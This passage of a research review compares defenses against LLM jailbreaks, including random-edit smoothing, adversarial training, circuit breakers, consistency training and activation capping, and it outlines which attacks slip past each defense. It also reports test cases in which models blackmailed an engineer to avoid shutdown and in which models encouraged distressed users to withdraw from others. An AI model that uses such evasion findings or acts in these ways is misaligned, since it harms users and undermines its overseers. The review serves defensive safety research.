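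In their analysis, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. Suppose that a suffix has 20 characters, that k is 2, and that each character changes with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The suffix survives in one copy only if none or one of its characters changes:

0.9²⁰ + 20 · 0.1 · 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.12 + 0.27 = 0.39

One edited copy therefore defeats the attack with a probability of about 0.61. With 11 independent copies, the defense succeeds if at least six defeat the attack, which has a probability of about 0.77. The table shows how this changes under other assumptions.

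| Attack | One copy defeats it | A majority of 11 copies defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix that fails after 2 changes | 61% | 77% |
| Same suffix, with each character changing with probability 0.2 | 93% | Over 99.9% |
| Suffix that fails after 3 changes | 32% | 11% |
| Role-play that the edits disrupt in one copy out of ten | 10% | 0.03% |

Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy, so it helps against a suffix that the edits usually break but makes things worse against one that survives them slightly more often than not. A readable role-play is even more likely to survive, because a model can follow a comic play with a few misspelled words as easily as a person can. If nearly every edited copy still elicits the vandal persona, voting does not help. More edits would eventually make the play unreadable, but they would also make ordinary requests unreadable.

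In the experiments, the standard suffix attack succeeded on 98% of requests against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2. With more than six copies and enough edits, SmoothLLM brought both rates below 1%. A version of the attack designed for SmoothLLM did no better. The defense also made the models less capable. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. A variant that answers the original, unedited prompt unless the copies indicate an attack avoided the drop in performance on an instruction-following test.

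SmoothLLM also did better against readable attacks than the example suggests. One attack in the study uses a second language model to write and refine persuasive prompts in normal English. SmoothLLM halved that attack's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. This doesn't necessarily show that readable prompts are sensitive to spelling, because voting alone lowers the success rate of an attack that usually fails. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 40% of the time without any edits, the chance that at least six of 11 copies succeed is only about 25%. Comparing the full defense with an undefended model doesn't separate this effect from the effect of the edits.

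*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random edits with rewrites that preserve the prompt's meaning, such as paraphrases, so the allowed set is based on meaning instead of characters. The paper reports a better balance between safety and usefulness on three attacks than other defenses of the time. However, a faithful paraphrase of a prompt for a comic play with a vandal in it keeps both the play and the vandal. Rewriting would probably stop a role-play only when it loses the scene, which would be a mistake if the user really wanted a play.

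### Suppressing attention hijacking

Ben-Tov and colleagues designed a more precise defense than random edits, which disrupt a suffix without using any knowledge of how it works. Their defense is based on their finding that suffixes dominate the template tokens at the end of the prompt. While the model processes a prompt, the defense ranks all the attention connections from the user's text to the template tokens by weight and reduces the contributions of the top 1% to a tenth of their original size. It requires no training and doesn't require detecting or locating a suffix.

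On about 1,500 suffix attacks, this defense cut the success rate from 60% to 9% in Gemma2-2B, 16% in Qwen2.5 and 24% in Llama 3.1. Scores on two general tests fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

The same precision probably means the defense works only against suffixes. In Ben-Tov and colleagues' comparison, the handcrafted jailbreak contributed much less to the template tokens than the optimized suffixes did, so weakening the largest contributions might have less effect on that jailbreak. Attacks that put the optimized tokens first may also get past the defense, since the later layers then attend mainly to the harmful request. The published results cover only suffixes, but the defense is worth testing against role-play, which also weakens refusal at the template tokens.

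### Training against worst-case changes

Adversarial training changes the model itself. Developers search for changes that make the model fail, train it to behave well on the altered inputs, and repeat. In mathematical form, they look for model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[max over δ in Δ of loss(x + δ; θ)]

For each training prompt x, the inner part finds the change δ in the allowed set Δ that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the model to reduce that loss, averaged over the prompts. For a jailbreak defense, the loss is high when the model gives a harmful answer and low when it refuses.

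For text, the inner search is slow because it means trying many combinations of tokens. Researchers have therefore moved the search inside the model. Continuous adversarial training alters the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer. Latent adversarial training alters the activations in later layers. In both cases, the altered numbers need not correspond to any text a person could type.

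Circuit breakers also act on activations, but they don't search for a worst case. Developers collect examples of harmful answers and train the model so that its activations on them no longer resemble those of the original model. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, give the loss as

loss = max(0, cosine similarity between the original and new activations)

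Suppose the original activation is (3, 4). A new activation of (6, 8) points in the same direction, so the loss is 1. A new activation of (4, −3) is perpendicular, so the loss is 0. A second loss term keeps the activations unchanged on harmless examples. The trained model can begin a harmful answer, but its output then tends to become gibberish.

These methods could, in principle, protect against persona shifts. An allowed set defined by activations includes any prompt that moves the activations no further than the limit, whatever the prompt's length or meaning. A role-play prompt also moves the activations, so it could fall inside this set even if it would be too long for a set limited to 20 added tokens. A model that withstood every activation change within the limit would then withstand the role-play too, even if nobody had anticipated it.

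Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested how much of this protection models gain. They applied several defenses to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and attacked each defended model with 100 harmful requests. The attacks included optimized suffixes, best-of-N's random alterations, and readable prompts refined by a second model. In another attack, a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, generated fluent prompts that would plausibly precede a given harmful answer. The table shows the success rates.

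| Defensive training | Optimized suffixes | Random alterations | Refined readable prompts | Fluent generated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original safety training | 39% | 99% | 30% | 98% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4% | 0% | 13% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 0% | 15% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 56% | 9% | 92% |
| Fluent prompts only | 20% | 88% | 13% | 23% |
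| Fluent prompts with altered embeddings | 8% | 0% | 8% | 32% |

The second, third and fourth rows confirm much of what the perturbation account predicts. Training on altered embeddings or activations protected the model against suffixes and, except with circuit breakers, against random alterations of the text. It also roughly halved the success of the refined prompts, but it did almost nothing against the fluent generated prompts. Training on fluent prompts alone protected the model well against more prompts of that type but little against random alterations. Only the combination in the last row, which is Hu and colleagues' own method, substantially reduced the success of all four attacks. Its result on fluent prompts is partly due to training on prompts from the same generator.

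Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to two separate sources of error. Training fails to find the worst change to each prompt, and a few hundred or thousand training prompts cover only a small part of natural language. Continuous and latent adversarial training address only the first. The fluent prompts also transferred between models much more often than suffixes did. In the terms of the dispute about images, adversarial training seems to have removed many of one model's bugs without changing its response to patterns that many models learn from text.

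A larger limit on the changes would probably not solve the problem. Hu and colleagues' version of continuous adversarial training limited the number of search steps but not the size of a change, and the fluent prompts still succeeded 88% of the time. The search starts from a fixed set of prompts and looks for changes that make a harmful answer more likely, so it may never reach the states that a coherent scene produces. Since the fluent prompts were not specifically role-plays, the experiment doesn't test persona shifts directly. Recording the model's position on the Assistant Axis during adversarial training would show whether the search ever moves the model out of character.

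The three models with altered embeddings or activations also refused more harmless requests. On a test of requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, they complied with 44% to 46%, compared with 66% for the original Llama model. Circuit breakers scored 67%, but their training data included that test.

### Attacks that take several turns

In 2024, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training seemed to stop nearly all attacks, but researchers had mostly tested them with automated single-message attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced testers to attack the same defenses through an ordinary chat window. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests, with 30 minutes per attempt. An attack counted as successful only if a human reviewer and an automated judge both accepted it.

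Against circuit breakers, the human testers succeeded on 51.7% of the requests. Six automated attacks succeeded on 8.3%, even though a request counted as a success if any of the six worked. Against latent adversarial training, the human testers succeeded on 75.4% and the automated attacks on 10.0%. Against a third defense, which trains the model to refuse by supervising its outputs, the automated attacks already succeeded on 68.3%, and the human testers succeeded on 87.9%.

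Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing human and automated attacks, because the two differed in several ways at once. The human testers could hold a conversation, learn from each refusal and change tactics. About 92% of the successful conversations took more than one turn, but the testers were not asked to succeed in a single turn.

One tester reported that the model with circuit breakers produced gibberish whenever certain terms came up, even in answers to innocent questions about what doctors do. This suggests that the defense responded partly to surface vocabulary. Testers disagreed about fictional framing. One found the circuit-breaker model almost immune to it. Another thought that latent adversarial training made the model more resistant to fiction than other models, but a colleague had a lot of success with fiction against the same defense. These are anecdotes, but they suggest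 that defenses against perturbations may offer some protection against stories.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found this gap with an automated attack, which opens with innocent questions and escalates gradually, building on the model's own answers. It succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers. The defense's developers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-message attacks that the model had not seen in training.

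To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier to tell harmful answers from harmless ones by the model's activations. It was right 99.9% of the time on ordinary single-message examples. They then took the final, harmful answers from five successful jailbreak conversations and fed them back to the model unchanged, with varying amounts of the preceding conversation. Adding one earlier exchange usually caused a sharp drop in the share of the answer's tokens that the classifier labeled harmful, and adding more tended to lower it further. A circuit breaker responds to activations typical of harmful answers, so it has little to respond to once the conversation has made the answer's activations look harmless.

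The failure of the perturbation defenses does not by itself support the persona account. The conversations in the study assign no character, and the model seems to treat the answer as harmless, whereas a model playing a villain would presumably recognize the harm and not care. Bullwinkel and colleagues also put the whole conversation into a single user message, so that the earlier answers no longer appeared as the model's own. The classifier's results hardly changed, although who had written those answers should have mattered if the model had been inferring its character from its past behavior. This is modest evidence, from five conversations and one family of models, but it points more to a gradual loss of the harm signal than to a change of persona.

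### Consistency training

Unlike the defenses described so far, which try to cover role-play indirectly, consistency training explicitly includes it in the allowed set. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) pair plain harmful requests that the model refuses with jailbreak-wrapped versions that it answers. They train the model to treat the wrapped request as it treats the plain one. For the stop sign question, the model would learn to respond as if the comic play were not there.

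They compare two variants. Bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, works on the model's words. The original model first answers the plain prompt, and its answer y becomes the target for the wrapped prompt. As *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the loss, training minimizes

−Σ log p(y | wrapped prompt)

summed over the wrapped versions. The model supplies its own targets, so nobody has to write refusals, and the targets stay up to date when the developer's policy changes.

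Activation consistency training, or ACT, works on the model's internal processing. It minimizes the average of

‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

where h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original model. The average runs over all layers, but only over the tokens at the end that both prompts share. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match the activations at every position, training became unstable. For a jailbreak that comes before the request, the shared ending includes the request itself. For one that adds text after it, little more than the template tokens may remain.

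The training set contained between 830 and 1,330 pairs, depending on the model. Its wrappers included role-plays, adversarial strings and long lists of harmless requests with a harmful one hidden among them. The table shows some of the results. The harmless requests in the last three columns resemble jailbreaks in style.

| Model | Attack success before | After BCT | After ACT | Harmless requests answered before | After BCT | After ACT |
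|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 3.5% | 13.5% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 33.7% | 72.4% | 98.1% | 92.4% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% | 97.1% | 89.4% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

BCT stopped most of the attacks. ACT did well on the older Gemma 2 but stopped only a minority of attacks on the newer models. However, it caused few or no extra refusals on these requests. On a separate set of human-labeled jailbreak attempts, BCT lowered Gemini's attack success rate from 47.2% to 8.4%, and ACT lowered it to 24.0%.

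It is hard to tell from these figures how well the training generalizes, because the test mixed jailbreaks used in training with new ones and the main results don't separate them. The improvement may also come more from the training pairs than from the idea of consistency. On Gemini, a standard method that trains the model to prefer the refusal over the harmful answer brought the attack success rate to 3.5%, about the same as BCT. On Gemma 3 27B, training on refusals from an older model lowered the rate to 6.1%, lower than BCT did, but the model then answered only 69.9% of the harmless requests. Any method that trains a model on many jailbreaks paired with refusals seems to work against similar jailbreaks.

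The two variants also affect the model's activations differently. In parallel experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, Irpan and colleagues tracked the distance between the activations for plain and wrapped prompts. ACT kept this distance small, as intended, but it grew during BCT. A BCT-trained model can therefore give the same answer to both prompts while processing them more differently than it did before training. If the same is true for jailbreaks, the model has not learned to ignore the wrapper but may have learned to recognize it and refuse.

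Gemini's answers to role-plays after training are consistent with this view. The BCT version tended to refuse outright, in the standard voice of an assistant. The ACT version more often played along without giving the harmful information. When asked to speak as a boastful expert, for example, it stayed boastful but gave warnings instead of instructions. A model can evidently play a character without complying with a harmful request, so a defense doesn't have to prevent role-play to prevent compliance.

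### When the context should change the answer

Consistency training assumes that a wrapped request deserves the same answer as the plain one, which is true only if nothing in the wrapper affects what the right answer is. The training method cannot check this, so it relies on the people who build the pairs to do so. They face a practical version of the old problem of defining a small change to a text.

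A user who really does maintain road signs for a town might say so before asking how to cut down a stop sign, but a model that has learned to ignore the context around that question will refuse anyway. Ignoring context can also lead a model to answer when it should refuse. Someone might ask how to dispose of old paint and add that it should end up in a neighbor's well. Only the context shows the harm, so a model that had learned to ignore context in general would answer. Irpan and colleagues reduced this second risk by keeping only pairs in which the model refused the plain request, so their training never rewarded answering a dangerous prompt.

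Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn to ignore too much. The clearest sign is that Gemini's answer rate on harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. The test had only 105 such requests, which are not typical of what users ask, and it recorded whether the model answered, not how well. They expect that adding harmless examples to the training, as is common practice, would repair much of the damage. They left these examples out to compare the methods in isolation.

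Consistency training also spreads the model's existing behavior, so if its answer to the plain prompt is bad, training will extend that answer to every wrapped version. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that the method can reinforce misbehavior the model already had.

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that training for one kind of consistency can weaken another. They used BCT to train Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejects its answers. The training worked, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay engaged under pressure, which is the wrong response to someone who keeps pressing for something dangerous. When they used BCT to train against jailbreaks, the success rate stayed almost unchanged at 51%, whereas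 Irpan and colleagues had reported a drop from 76.4% to 11.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Both teams trained only the attention layers, but Gautam and colleagues trained them by adding small sets of new weights, and they caution that full fine-tuning may behave differently. The success rates before training also differ, so the two tests were probably not equally hard.

### From one persona to 43 others

Gautam and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether a perturbation defense can protect against a change of persona. Their attack places up to 32 biographical facts about a person before a question. Each fact is harmless and none names the person, but together they can lead a model to speak as that person and adopt their views. They trained Gemma 3 27B on only one persona, Adolf Hitler, using 200 examples that taught it to answer as it would without the facts. They tested it on 44 personas,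 including other tyrants, fictional villains and admired cultural figures.

BCT stopped the model from adopting any of the 44 identities, however many facts the prompt contained, and left its answers about values intact. A new variant, which matches activations inside the layers' processing units, also stopped the adoption but made the model's ordinary answers less aligned. ACT worked for only some personas. On the simplest reading of the two accounts, a defense that treats persona cues as noise should not have generalized this well from one character to so many. However, the test used four questions about identity and values and no requests for dangerous help, so it is better evidence of resistance to personas than to jailbreaks.

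All 44 personas also had the same format, a list of facts before a question. When the researchers put the facts after the question, none of the consistency methods protected the model. The evidence about the character was the same in both positions, so a model with a more stable Assistant persona should have resisted both. The training seems to have taught the model to disregard biographical facts when they come before the question, much as Claude v1.3 had apparently learned to refuse one format of role-play in 2023.

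## Defenses built on the persona account

If a jailbreak works by replacing the Assistant with another character, developers can defend against it by anchoring the Assistant, or making it harder for any context to move the model out of that persona. This should work against unanticipated role-plays, however an attacker words them. It should also help in long conversations where a model drifts out of character without an attack. But it may not stop an input that makes the model behave wrongly while it remains the Assistant, which is how Marks and colleagues explain suffix attacks.

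The stop sign example illustrates both parts of this prediction. The comic play lowered the Assistant's weight to 0.25 and raised the chance of an answer from 2% to 68%. If an anchor keeps the Assistant's weight at 0.95 even inside the play, the chance of an answer is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.90, or about 6%. If a suffix instead leaves the weights unchanged and raises the Assistant's own chance of answering to 68%, the anchor makes no difference, because the Assistant already has almost all the weight.

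Developers can anchor the persona by adjusting a model's activations while it runs, or try to train a more stable character. Researchers have tested activation adjustments against persona jailbreaks, but studies of the training methods have mostly measured general behavior.

### Activation capping

*The Assistant Axis* tests two ways of holding a running model near the Assistant. Both use the direction in activation space that separates the default Assistant from other roles. Constant steering adds a fixed amount of this direction at every token. Activation capping adds it only when the activations have moved too far from the Assistant:

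h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is a threshold. The product ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on the axis. Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 2, the smaller of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, so the rule adds 3v and raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the smaller of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0, so the rule leaves h unchanged.

The cap is a minimum, despite its name. It leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, so it shouldn't directly erase information about the subject of the conversation. The table compares the cap with constant steering of strength 3.

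| Original position | After constant steering | After capping at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −1 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 10 | 7 |

Constant steering changes activations that were already normal, and it can leave a model that has moved very far from the Assistant well below the threshold. Anthropic says constant steering risks making a model less capable, and describes capping as a lighter intervention that leaves most behavior unchanged.

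Lu and colleagues chose the threshold from the positions of 912,000 answers in which a model acted either as the Assistant or as another character. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. This threshold was close to the average position of the Assistant's own answers. If those answers are spread evenly around their average, about half of them fall below the threshold, so capping would alter many ordinary answers, though usually by a small amount.

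Capping was useful only when applied to several neighboring layers at once. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

### Results against persona jailbreaks

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 of Shah and colleagues' persona jailbreaks. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, although Anthropic's summary of the work gives the reduction as roughly 50%.

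They also ran four capability tests, covering instruction following (541 problems), general knowledge (1,400), mathematics (1,000) and emotional intelligence (171). They included emotional intelligence because they suspected that capping might weaken it. Capping did not reduce overall performance on these tests, and some settings slightly improved the scores.

The reduction is large, but many attacks still worked. The original success rates were 65.3% to 88.5%, so a 60% reduction leaves between 26% and 35%. If capping had fully restored the Assistant, and the change of character had been the only reason the attacks worked, the rate should have fallen to about that of the questions alone, which was at most 4.5%.

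The axis might capture only part of what makes the Assistant refuse, and some prompts might work through a fictional frame or an excuse instead of a change of character. The figure may also be slightly optimistic, because Lu and colleagues picked the best of many settings using the same kind of jailbreaks and the same capability tests.

The choice of direction seems to matter. Capping activations along the leading component of the map of roles, a similar but not identical direction, reduced harmful answers by less.

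These evaluations cover persona jailbreaks and drifting conversations, but not suffix attacks or many-shot jailbreaking. The persona account's most distinctive prediction is that anchoring should fail against attacks that don't change the character, and this remains untested for capping. Without that test, the results also fit a simpler explanation, that capping makes a model more cautious whatever the attack. Zhong and Li found that the refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to the axis in two smaller models, which counts somewhat against this explanation because moving along the axis would not directly add much refusal. But later layers could still turn a more Assistant-like activation into a refusal.

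### Drift without an attacker

To test capping on unintended drift, Lu and colleagues replayed conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a simulated user who had become convinced that Qwen was conscious mentioned that relatives were worried, and Qwen replied that the user was not losing touch with reality. In two others, Qwen and Llama encouraged distressed users to withdraw from other people, and Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, Qwen was more measured about consciousness, both models suggested contact with other people, and Llama responded to the signs of serious distress.

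The user's messages were identical in both versions, which made the test harder in one respect because the simulated user kept responding as though the model had been encouraging. But a few conversations can't show how often capping would help, and the researchers had also used these cases to check their choice of setting.

Drift may be more common than those experiments suggest. Lu and colleagues' coding conversations, which stayed close to the Assistant, ran to at most 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) examines long sessions in which models work as coding agents. It covers 23 models from 10 organizations and finds substantial drift in some of them. The drift mainly affected how the models spoke and presented themselves. Neither a model's family nor whether it was a reasoning model reliably predicted how far it drifted.

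Compacting the conversation (replacing earlier parts with a shorter version) did not reliably reset the model. A one-off anchor largely restored the usual Assistant style and helped in all 23 models. This suggests that anchoring can generalize across models, at least for style and identity, but it doesn't show that anchored models would be more likely to refuse a harmful request.

### Protecting the character during fine-tuning

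Capping has to run whenever anyone uses the model. Training methods try to build the stability into the model itself.

Fine-tuning can accidentally change a model's character, as when training on insecure code made models broadly malicious. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy called preventative steering. Developers add the persona vector for an unwanted trait, such as evil, to the model's activations during fine-tuning, then stop adding it when training ends. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that with the vector added, the model doesn't need to move in that direction itself to fit the data.

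Suppose that the training data fits best when the model's projection on the evil vector is 4, and that the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the model's own projection, p, to 4. If developers add an amount s, training moves the total, p + s, toward 4, so

p ≈ 4 − s

When s is 4, the model's own projection stays near 0, and it remains there when the developers remove the added vector. When s is 6, its projection ends up at −2, an overcorrection. Developers could instead fine-tune normally and subtract 4 from the finished model's projection, but they would have to steer the model every time it ran.

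Preventative steering protects a model's character from changes caused by training data, not by prompts. Chen and colleagues evaluated it by how strongly the fine-tuned models showed the unwanted traits, which measures general behavior rather than jailbreak resistance. A model could keep its original character through fine-tuning and still be as easy to jailbreak as before.

### Training a character that lasts

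Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI also use character training, which gives the Assistant chosen traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, but they have not published full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built the first open version in *Open Character Training*. They trained three models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, each with at most eight billion parameters, to adopt 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones.

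For each character, the researchers wrote about ten statements in the first person. The humorous character's list included a willingness to tease people gently. A larger model answered a set of prompts while following the statements, and the smaller model learned to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model, now partly in character, then wrote 10,000 descriptions of itself and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers trained it on this material to teach it details of the character that were not in the original list.

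The researchers then tested whether the characters persisted when the models were told to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. A classifier tried to identify which of the 11 characters each answer came from. Models given a character only through a system prompt often reverted to a generic assistant. Characters created by steering persisted well in two of the models but poorly in Alibaba's. Fully trained characters were the easiest to recognize on average.

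In another test, the original model answered a question in its usual style, and the trained model then responded to a request to say more. The first answer suggested a generic assistant persona, so a weak character should have reverted to that persona. The table shows the classifier's scores, where 1 would mean it identified every character correctly.

| Model | Without the self-written material | Full character training |
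|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The extra training seems to have raised the new character's weight in the mixture of personas enough for it to persist despite a contrary example. A defense against persona jailbreaks needs this kind of stability. But Maiya and colleagues did not measure whether it made the models refuse more jailbreaks. They tested attempts to bring back an ordinary assistant, which is the persona that a jailbreak tries to remove.

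The classifier also scored answers more on their manner than on their content. In one example, a user asks where to buy steroids, and several characters each decline in their own voice. A model could give harmful instructions and still be just as recognizably sarcastic. The method also works for a malicious character, so the safety of a well-anchored model depends on which character its developers chose.

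### Better role models in the training text

Another approach starts during pre-training, before the Assistant exists. Pre-training text contains a lot of writing about AI, including stories about rebellious machines and research on how AI systems might deceive people. On the persona account, a model could draw on this writing to predict how an AI assistant behaves.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by pre-training 6.9-billion-parameter models on different text. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers gave each model 4,174 short scenarios and asked it to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned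 one. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Pre-training text | Scenarios based on articles | Scenarios based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

The synthetic documents described situations like those in the article scenarios, but the good examples also helped in the textbook scenarios, which none of the documents were written for. Adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones. After identical post-training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article scenarios, compared with 9% for the model that had seen good examples. Average scores on seven capability tests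 fell by two to four percentage points.

Good role models increase the mixture's weight on well-behaved versions of the Assistant before post-training begins. One result is harder to explain this way: after post-training, the model that had seen extra examples of bad behavior made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training.

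The main experiments measure choices in fictional scenarios, not jailbreak resistance. The synthetic documents are about AIs that deceive people or seek power, while a jailbreak usually involves a user who wants help with something harmful. Tice and colleagues also found that examples of well-behaved AIs did not protect a model against emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly unsafe data makes a model misbehave broadly. The model's better default character was therefore no harder to change, at least by further training.

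*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds documents at a later stage, between pre-training and alignment training. These documents discuss the model's specification, which describes how the model should behave. Two models given identical alignment training afterward could adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed. The documents therefore affect how a model generalizes from its alignment training, but this is again evidence about general behavior.

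### Teaching reasons as well as behavior

Some of the best evidence on which kinds of character training generalize comes from research on a problem other than jailbreaks. In fictional tests, several AI models acting on their own had done things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to prevent this in Anthropic's models. Three of its tests tempted a model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on average after different kinds of training.

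| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None added | None | 22% |
| The model resists temptations like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of situation, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of these reasoned answers | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

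Showing the model the right action helped only a little, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Answers that also explained the reasons worked much better. The advice examples were the most efficient, although in them the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. They also did best overall on an automated audit of a wider range of misbehavior. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, since the rate rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to follow its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave.

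Researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the fictional scenario had a name other than Claude. They suggest that the other names detached the model from its safety-trained character and made it fall back on what pre-training had taught it about AIs. They also found that trained models answered differently when asked about Claude's beliefs than when asked about their own. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so the training had not fully attached the model to the persona.

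None of these results measures resistance to jailbreaks. Kutasov and colleagues treat a weakness to one specific jailbreak as a narrow problem and consider it sensible to train directly on that jailbreak. They therefore did not regard every jailbreak as a sign of a weak character, though character training could still have a broader benefit.

One experiment links the two problems. The researchers took training conversations that mostly contained harmful requests or jailbreak attempts and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of software tools. The tools were of no use for the requests, and the users' messages stayed the same. Training on a mixture that included these versions gave a small but significant improvement on the temptation tests. Learning to refuse in more varied contexts thus carried over to situations where nobody had made a harmful request. An experiment on whether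 character training improves resistance to jailbreaks would be a better test of anchoring.

More recent experience at Anthropic is less encouraging. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This judgment comes from a statement of research priorities, not a controlled experiment, but it deserves weight because Lindsey co-wrote both the persona selection model and *The Assistant Axis*.

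The remark is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, whose most obvious training method also generalized poorly. Their advice examples show that some character training can generalize to quite different situations. But a jailbreak defense has to work in whatever context an attacker finds, so a character that holds up in most contexts may still be vulnerable in many others.

### Problems that anchoring may cause or miss

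People often want a model to play a character, and a defense that holds it near the Assistant persona could make it worse at fiction. Capping still allows some role-play. In the insider trading conversation, the capped Qwen played the broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested ethical alternatives. But none of the four capability tests measured whether a model could write a convincing villain.

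Lu and colleagues also found that requests for a particular authorial voice tend to move models away from the Assistant, so capping would affect ordinary creative writing as well as attacks. It would also affect the angel and the demon similarly, since they lie at similar distances from the Assistant. Capping a direction for a harmful trait instead might spare the angel, but it would miss harmful characters who lack that trait.

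A more serious concern is that the Assistant's end of the axis may also represent eagerness to help. The axis includes anything that distinguishes the Assistant from other roles, whether or not it makes the model safer. In Llama, the traits most similar to the Assistant include "generous" and "supportive", which could make the model more willing to go along with a harmful request.

Some answers from constant steering show that a model can drop a character without refusing the request. One prompt told Llama to be a scientist who rejects contrary evidence, then asked how to design an experiment that would confirm his hypothesis. The unsteered model boasted about cherry-picking participants. After steering toward the Assistant, the model stopped boasting but still offered steps for obtaining the desired result. Overall, steering still protected against persona jailbreaks, making the answer harmless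 in most cases and slightly increasing refusals in some models.

However, those prompts all worked by moving the model away from the Assistant. Many-shot jailbreaking may instead shift it toward a more compliant version of the Assistant. Pushing the model toward the Assistant might then have no effect on the attack, or strengthen it if the axis represents compliance.

A harmful request can also succeed while the model is fully in character as the Assistant, such as when it accepts a false excuse or doesn't recognize the harm. An anchor would have little to correct in these cases. Even in the insider trading conversation, uncapped Qwen sometimes helped with the fake passport after it had returned to the Assistant's normal range.

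Anchoring also preserves any faults the Assistant already has. In the test where Kutasov and colleagues changed the AI's name, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less under its own name, but still quite often. Anchoring it more strongly to the Claude persona would have removed only the misbehavior that came from leaving that persona.

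## Defenses that judge the request or the answer

A suffix and a comic play can both get a model to explain how to cut down a stop sign, and the explanations will be much the same. A separate program, called a classifier, can therefore check the answer and block it in the same way whether the model misread the request or changed character. The classifier scores how harmful a text is, and the developer blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold.

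With a classifier in place, an attack has to succeed twice:

P(user gets a harmful answer) = P(model complies) · P(classifier misses the answer | model complies)

If the comic play gets an answer 68% of the time and the classifier misses 5% of those answers, 3.4% of attempts succeed. The miss rate for this attack's answers could be far higher than the rate for ordinary harmful text, since an attacker who knows about the classifier will look for answers that it misses.

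### The same two accounts, one level up

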